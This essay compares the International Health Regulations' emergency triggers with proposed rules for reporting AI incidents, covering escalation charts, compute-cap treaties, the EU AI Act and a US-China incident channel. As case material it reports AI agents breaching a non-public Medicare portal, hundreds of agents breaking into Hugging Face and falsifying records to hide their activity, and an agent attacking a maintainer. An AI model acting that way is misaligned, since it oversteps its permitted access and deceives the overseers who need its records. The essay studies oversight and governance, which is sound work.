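The combined threshold lies between the two separate ones. When the decisions are tied together, the warning is delayed until the danger reaches 22 percent, although 5 percent would have justified it, and the vaccine is bought before the evidence justifies the expense. An automatic consequence raises the threshold for an alarm whenever the consequence on its own would need stronger evidence than the alarm does.

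The formula omits the option of waiting. If a week will bring decisive information and the delay would do little harm, an official may reasonably wait even when *p* is above the threshold. The formula also omits the effect of repeated false alarms, which may lead governments to take the next alarm less seriously.

Officials who expect to be attacked personally for a false alarm will behave as if *C* were larger. With *B* at 19, adding 5 units of blame to a *C* of 1 raises the threshold from 5 to 24 percent, although nothing about the disease has changed. Adding 20 units of blame for silence to *B* instead would lower the threshold to 2.5 percent. The two kinds of blame are rarely equal. A tourism minister can point to the bookings lost to a false alarm, but an alarm that stops an epidemic may also look false because there are few victims.

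There is some evidence of this after 2009. The Stocking panel listed criticism over H1N1 among the causes of the delay in 2014. *Lack of Cultural Competency in International Aid Responses*, a study of the response in Liberia, argues that the H1N1 "overreaction" hastened WHO's retreat into a more passive role, which led it to hesitate over Ebola. After criticism that WHO had acted late in 2014 and 2020, Tedros declared the mpox emergency in 2022 against the preference of most of his advisers, and the Bundibugyo emergency in 2026 before his advisers had met.

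The refusals of 2018 and 2019 do not fit this pattern, since the Ebola disaster in West Africa was still recent. One explanation is that Chan and WHO's staff had taken the blame for 2014, while the refusals came from an outside committee whose members had less to fear from declaring late. The response also already had a vaccine and a large staff, so the committee saw little benefit in declaring. Tedros could have overruled the committee, but following its advice gave him some protection if it turned out to be wrong.

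## Triggers for an international AI emergency

Nobody has the power to declare an international emergency over artificial intelligence (AI), and no treaty requires a government to tell others within a day about a dangerous AI incident. Some authors want to fill this gap with parts of the International Health Regulations (IHR). Others distrust alarms and would prefer a fixed limit on the computing power developers may use. European law and at least one large AI company already use thresholds, criteria and case-by-case judgment to decide when an AI model counts as dangerous.

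### Proposals that borrow from the IHR

*The World Is Not Prepared for an AI Emergency* asks who would decide that an AI incident had become an international emergency, and cites WHO's power to declare a health emergency as a model. It argues that governments already have the legal tools and need only agree on how and when to use them, without building complicated new institutions. Planning ahead would help, but the Director-General can declare a PHEIC only because governments gave the office that power in a binding text. No official has a comparable power over AI, so at least one new legal mandate seems unavoidable.

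The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), led by Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge, models intervention in an AI emergency on the IHR Emergency Committee, within a UN-centred system. Copying the committee would not be enough, because someone would still have to convene the experts, as the Ebola delay of 2014 showed, and declare the emergency.

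*Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) makes a more detailed proposal. Its flow chart uses eight criteria to sort each incident into one of three outcomes: "escalate" (governments need to coordinate), "alert" (they should share information or offer help) or "discard". The "alert" outcome resembles the intermediate alert that governments left out of the IHR in 2024. The chart does not specify who should decide the outcome.

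Gomez and colleagues modelled one criterion on the always-notifiable diseases. Three kinds of incident go straight to "escalate", even if nobody can yet show any harm:

- an AI system helps someone towards a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- a model's weights, the numbers that anyone would need to run a copy of it, leave the developer's control without permission;
- the developer loses control of the system.

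The other criteria are how severe the harm is, whether it crosses borders, whether anyone can reverse it, and whether a near miss revealed a weakness that other systems share. Assessors can also judge small incidents together if they have a common cause.

The researchers tried the chart on ten incidents. It classified five as "escalate", two as "alert" and three as "discard". One of the discarded incidents was an alleged plot in India to use the poison ricin, where nobody had confirmed that AI played any part. It was discarded because the chart's first question is whether AI was a cause. Annex 2 of the IHR, by contrast, covers events of unknown cause. The chart lets assessors state how confident they are about the cause, but it could still lead them to discard an incident that most needs investigating.

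Gomez and colleagues also left out novelty because they thought it could not justify escalation by itself. Novelty isn't enough in Annex 2 either, where an unusual event needs a second "yes". Ten incidents are too few to show how often the chart would go wrong, and the people who designed the chart also chose and scored the incidents.

An older proposal, *Taking control* (2023), starts at the national level. Governments would build systems to identify an imminent AI emergency and respond quickly, and would test them with regular drills. National regulation would then become the basis for an international body.

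### Treaties with a fixed limit

Training a large AI model takes an enormous number of calculations. Developers can count or estimate the total, so a treaty can limit it. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) drafted such a treaty with two limits. States would agree not to develop AI systems beyond a "Moratorium Threshold", and a separate "Danger Threshold" would require them to regulate.

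The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a California research group that has long warned of human extinction from AI, published a longer draft in November 2025, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). The draft proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would ban training runs above 10^24 calculations and monitor those above 10^22. A technical body could revise the limits.

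Under these treaties, the ban would apply without anyone having to declare an emergency. It would depend on a measurement, whether or not the model had harmed anyone. The rule for always-notifiable diseases also depends on a fact rather than a forecast. But a case of smallpox creates only a duty to report, whereas crossing MIRI's upper limit would break the treaty.

These are drafts by researchers, and no government has adopted any of them. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* comes from the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by two of MIRI's leaders, and says that its drafters are not policymakers or well versed in international law.

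### The European Union's threshold, criteria and panel

The EU AI Act puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose AI models that pose "systemic risk", including testing the models, reducing the risks they find, and reporting serious incidents. A model can be classified as posing systemic risk in ways that closely resemble the three triggers in the IHR.

| | Health (IHR) | AI (EU AI Act) |
|---|---|---|
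| Fixed trigger | one case of any of four diseases | more than 10^25 calculations in training |
| Criteria | four questions, two "yes" answers | a list including model size, test results and number of users, with no rule for counting |
| Judgment | the Director-General, with advice from a committee | the European Commission, by itself or after an alert from its scientific panel |
| Result | reporting, or a PHEIC | continuing duties for the developer |

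A model that reaches the computing threshold is only presumed to pose systemic risk. Its developer must notify the Commission within two weeks but may argue that the model does not pose such a risk. The threshold is easy to apply, but it measures how much computation went into training a model, which is only loosely related to how dangerous the model is. WHO's influenza phases had a similar fault in 2009. The EU's criteria and the Commission's judgment partly make up for the threshold's fault, since they can cover a dangerous model below it.

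The EU's scientific panel has an advantage over an IHR Emergency Committee because its independent experts can alert the Commission on their own initiative, while IHR experts must wait for the Director-General to convene them. The Commission can still decline to act, but the panel can advise it without being asked.

None of this amounts to declaring an emergency. The Act's label means that a model needs careful handling, possibly for years, whether or not something has just gone wrong. The EU's voluntary code of practice for such models comes a little closer. According to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025), the code asks developers to estimate when they might build a model beyond their highest risk tier, so that authorities can plan, and recommends "trigger points" for further testing. Under the code, reporting a serious incident is also not an admission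 of wrongdoing, a principle that is just as necessary in the IHR.

### OpenAI's judgment of its own model

AI companies also judge their own models. The highest danger level in OpenAI's safety policy is "Critical". On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said it "cannot rule out" that its unreleased model GPT-6 Astra had reached that level for cyberattacks. It confirmed on 1 September that the model had, and two days later it began releasing the model to selected customers, keeping the full cyber capabilities for a small group of testers.

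OpenAI's August statement, like the Bundibugyo declaration of May 2026, raised an alarm on incomplete evidence. It also usefully separated a suspicion from a finding, which the IHR do not do in public. An international body could do the same, warning other governments when it announces a suspicion and leaving stronger measures until it announces a finding.

But OpenAI, which would profit from the model, also decided how dangerous it was. A Director-General may worry about offending governments but does not profit from the disease. Nobody outside OpenAI had to agree to either statement, and a less cautious company could have kept its doubts private in August.

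### A test case: the Medicare portal

An incident in Australia shows what reporting rules would have to deal with. On 18 June 2026 (early on 19 June in Australia), an OpenAI agent researching medical spending entered a government website that publishes statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and opened files that were not public. An agent is an AI system that carries out tasks by itself. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs what followed from official emails and text messages. The dates in the table are Australian.

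| Date in 2026 | What happened | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | the agent enters the portal | 0 |
| by 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident internally | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency responsible | 83 |
| 11 September | the agency's staff see the email | 84 |
| 15 September | staff confirm the weakness and take the portal offline | 88 |
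| 19 September | the prime minister's office and the AI Safety Institute hear of it | 92 |

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the breach public on 24 September. OpenAI says it learned of the breach only in August, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs called to appear at Australian Senate inquiry on AI* (2026). The company found it while reviewing billions of past agent runs, so most of the delay came before anyone knew about the breach, as in the Bundibugyo epidemic.

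The 29 days between OpenAI's internal record and its email are harder to excuse. If the IHR's limits of 48 hours for assessment and 24 hours for notification had applied to OpenAI from 12 August, they would have expired on 15 August, 26 days before the email. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told an Australian parliamentary inquiry that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first. He conceded that it should have told the people affected much sooner, even with partial information, as Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports.

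A rule worded like the IHR's would encourage explanations like Kwon's first one. Its 24 hours would run from the end of the assessment, so OpenAI could have claimed for the whole 29 days that the 24 hours had not begun. The IHR's rule on risks that a state discovers abroad would be a better model, because its 24 hours run from the moment the state receives the evidence. Under such a rule, a warning would have been due by about 13 August.

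The email then took nine days to reach the prime minister's office. OpenAI had sent it to an address for tips from the public, which staff checked once a day, and a weekend followed. The IHR require each state to have a focal point that WHO can reach at any time. Governments could easily set up similar focal points for AI, which would probably have prevented most of the nine-day delay.

### Would anyone have had to report it?

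The main AI laws would probably not have required OpenAI to report this incident. Gomez and colleagues found that the EU AI Act and SB 53, a Californian law on the most advanced AI models, mostly require harm to have occurred first. Under SB 53, even the theft of a model's weights counts only if it leads to death, injury or property damage. The only exception they found is for a model that deceives its own developer to escape control, whereas the Medicare agent got past a website's restrictions. SB 53 sets better deadlines than the IHR, giving developers 15 days from the discovery of an incident, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury, but these deadlines apply only to incidents the law covers. Australia had no mandatory scheme for AI incidents at the time, but its government is now considering one.

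The four questions in Annex 2 are broader. The next table rewords them for AI and applies them to what people knew in September 2026. The table is only an illustration, because no authority has adopted such a test.

| Reworded question | Answer | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Is the impact serious? | probably no | OpenAI found no sign that the agent had seen patient records, and ministers called the impact minor |
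| Is the event unusual or unexpected? | yes | it was the first of its kind in Australia |
| Is there a significant risk that it will affect other countries? | yes | OpenAI was finding similar incidents elsewhere and has since informed more than 100 organizations worldwide |
| Is there a significant risk that governments will restrict the service? | uncertain | the breach added to pressure for tougher AI laws |

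Two "yes" answers would make the incident notifiable without proof of serious harm, which seems right. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* quotes Albanese saying that the agent "didn't accept 'no' for an answer", and other governments would want to know about that even if this website held little of value.

The result depends heavily on how the third question is worded, though. An infection has to reach a country before it can spread there, but people in most countries can use the same AI model on the same day. If the question is whether the model could do the same thing elsewhere, the answer will nearly always be "yes", and nearly every unusual incident will be notifiable. If the question is whether other countries could be harmed before the developer can stop the model, the answer in September for the Medicare agent was probably "no", because its task had ended months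 before, and the incident would have only one clear "yes".

The answer to the first question depends almost as much on wording. Under the guidance to Annex 2, an event counts as serious if a country needs outside help to investigate it. Australia needed OpenAI's records to find out what had happened, so a close copy of that guidance would change the answer to "yes".

### The channel between Washington and Beijing

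The United States and China have come closest to creating an international duty to warn, although so far they have agreed on little beyond the idea. On 25 September 2026, after a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi, the White House announced a "bilateral communication channel" for AI incidents, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). The two countries would also hold a separate dialogue on the risks and benefits of what the Trump administration calls "super intelligence". According to InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026), the announcement did not specify when the channel would open, which incidents would justify using it or what each side would tell the other.

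On 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent still spoke of an agreement to establish the channel, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). After Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen later that month, Bessent said they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement recorded this. Neither that account nor Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* reports a threshold or an opening date for the channel, so it appears not to have been established yet.

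In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the consultant Paul Triolo suggests that an agent's unauthorized access to websites in either country would likely trigger a call. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution instead expects the two governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. If the Medicare portal had been in China, the incident would have met Triolo's trigger but not Chan's.

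Triolo also points out that each government must first require its own companies to report serious incidents. Otherwise an American official could learn of an incident from the press and have little to add when called about it.

A channel between two governments also leaves out every other country, as it would have left out Australia, whose website the agent entered. WHO, by contrast, can warn every member state at once, as it did about Wuhan.

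### What AI rules could take from the IHR

A short list beside an open test would suit AI as well as it suits disease. Theft of a model's weights belongs on the list, because it is fairly definite and nobody can undo it once copies are circulating. Loss of control is more important but much harder to define. Gomez and colleagues gave only an "alert" to a case of an agent publicly attacking a software maintainer who had rejected its work, so by loss of control they seem to have meant something more drastic than an agent exceeding its instructions. A list entry that needs this much interpretation will not settle arguments the way a smallpox diagnosis does. The open test would cover incidents that no one thought to list, which is likely to matter even more for AI than for disease.

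Reports from third parties would help too, as they did with the Wuhan cluster. Security researchers discovered an exposed database on a platform for AI agents. Journalists, intelligence analysts and media auditors uncovered a Russian influence campaign that used AI, and Gomez and colleagues think it would not have shown up even in pooled data from all the developers. An international body should be free to use such sources and to ask a developer to respond by a deadline. But outside reports would not reveal every incident. Kwon agreed that the Medicare breach might never have come to light if OpenAI had not reported it.

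Governments should also avoid attaching expensive automatic consequences to an emergency declaration. For AI, the equivalent of the 2009 vaccine contracts would be a rule that every declared emergency halts training at the largest companies or cuts off a widely used model. Such steps might sometimes be right, but they should require a separate decision. The declaration itself should trigger only reporting and consultation.

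Governments have their own reasons for secrecy, which AI rules would have to allow for. After learning of the Medicare breach, the agency's security chief planned to ask OpenAI to agree not to publish anything about it without mutual consent. He may only have wanted time to secure the site. Health ministries have also asked for time, and the IHR provides for a confidential report at first, which the international body can share with other governments once certain conditions are met. The same approach is probably right for AI.

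### Where the comparison with disease fails

Private companies hold most of the evidence about AI. In an outbreak, a health ministry has hospitals and laboratories, and doctors from other organizations can examine the patients. When an AI system misbehaves, the records are usually on the developer's computers. Gomez and colleagues call this "detection asymmetry": developers can see the dangerous behaviour but often not the harm it causes, while the people who could judge the harm do not know that anything has happened. Developers also have the least reason to report. A treaty that binds only states, as the IHR do, would therefore place no direct duty on the companies that hold the evidence. Each state would have to pass laws requiring its companies to report and keep their records, and the international body would need to be able to question companies directly.

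AI incidents can also be over before an expert committee could meet. The Medicare agent did its work in about an hour. In July 2026 nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI software, and falsified records to try to hide their activity. Governments have hidden disease outbreaks, but a virus can't falsify records as these agents did. An international AI body would need staff on duty at all hours with authority to send a warning immediately. The committee would review it a day or two later, as happened with Bundibugyo Ebola. Because a decision made within hours is more likely to be wrong, the warning should lapse after a few days unless the committee supports it.

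Other AI harms build up slowly and never become an "event". OpenAI has estimated that about 0.07 percent of weekly ChatGPT users, or around 500,000 people, show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. That figure does not show that ChatGPT caused the problems. A notification deadline set in hours is also unworkable for a harm with no clear beginning. Gomez and colleagues suggest agreeing on a normal rate and escalating when the rate rises abnormally. The IHR treat cholera in a similar way, but epidemiologists have decades of cholera figures, while the normal rate for AI harms is mostly unknown outside the companies.

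The underlying problem is that AI incidents have no settled case definition. WHO can publish a definition of SARS, and a laboratory can test a sample against it, but regulators and researchers still disagree about whether an AI incident must involve actual harm or whether a near miss counts. SB 53 nonetheless defines catastrophe as death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than a billion dollars in damage. That threshold is clear, but it would exclude almost everything an early warning is meant to catch. Any list of AI emergencies written now should be short and be reviewed every year or two, much as the experts behind Annex 2 wanted for theirs.

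### The case for fixed limits

MIRI's supporters could reply that all this addresses the wrong problem, because an international alarm depends on someone being willing to raise it, and that person will come under pressure from those with the most to lose. The history of the IHR offers plenty of support for this view, including the "hostile act" memo of 2014 and the committee's refusals in 2019. *Emergency Powers in Response to COVID-19* (2020) records the complaint that WHO assesses emergencies opaquely. The pressure over AI would be heavier, since governments see it as a source of national power. Trump has said that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of it.

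Finding independent experts would also be a problem. Many of the people who best understand advanced AI work for the companies that build it, and staff of Alibaba Cloud, Tencent and MiniMax contributed to the World Internet Conference's proposal. WHO was criticized in 2010 over advisers with much looser ties to industry.

Supporters of fixed limits can also argue from timing. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) holds that catastrophe is the most likely outcome if anyone builds a superhuman AI with present methods. On that view, an alarm system modelled on the IHR is nearly useless because it responds to an event that has already begun. A limit on computing applies before the dangerous system exists, and officials don't need courage to check whether it has been exceeded.

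People who think catastrophe much less likely will find this less convincing, but they can still accept the point about pressure. A fixed limit still requires judgment, which is a difficulty for them and for MIRI. The EU's threshold is ten times MIRI's upper limit, so neither number can simply follow from what scientists know about danger. Someone also has to revise the limit as developers find ways to get more out of the same amount of computing. MIRI's draft gives this job to the technical body, and companies would lobby it to raise the number. Its discretion would at least be easier to monitor, because a revision applies to every developer and nobody has to make one in the middle of a crisis.

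A training limit also does not address models that already exist, and Australia would not have learned about the Medicare agent through one. Governments that adopted a limit would still need a way to report incidents and warn each other. Fixed limits suit decisions about what developers may build, which governments can make slowly and in public. Warnings about unexpected events are better left to judgment, because a rule written years earlier may not fit.

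Fixed rules also need enforcement. The 1969 health regulations gave governments almost no discretion over reporting cholera, but those that feared for their trade often failed to report it. A limit on computing would be open to the same evasion, with far more money at stake, unless inspectors could enter data centres and measure computing use themselves.
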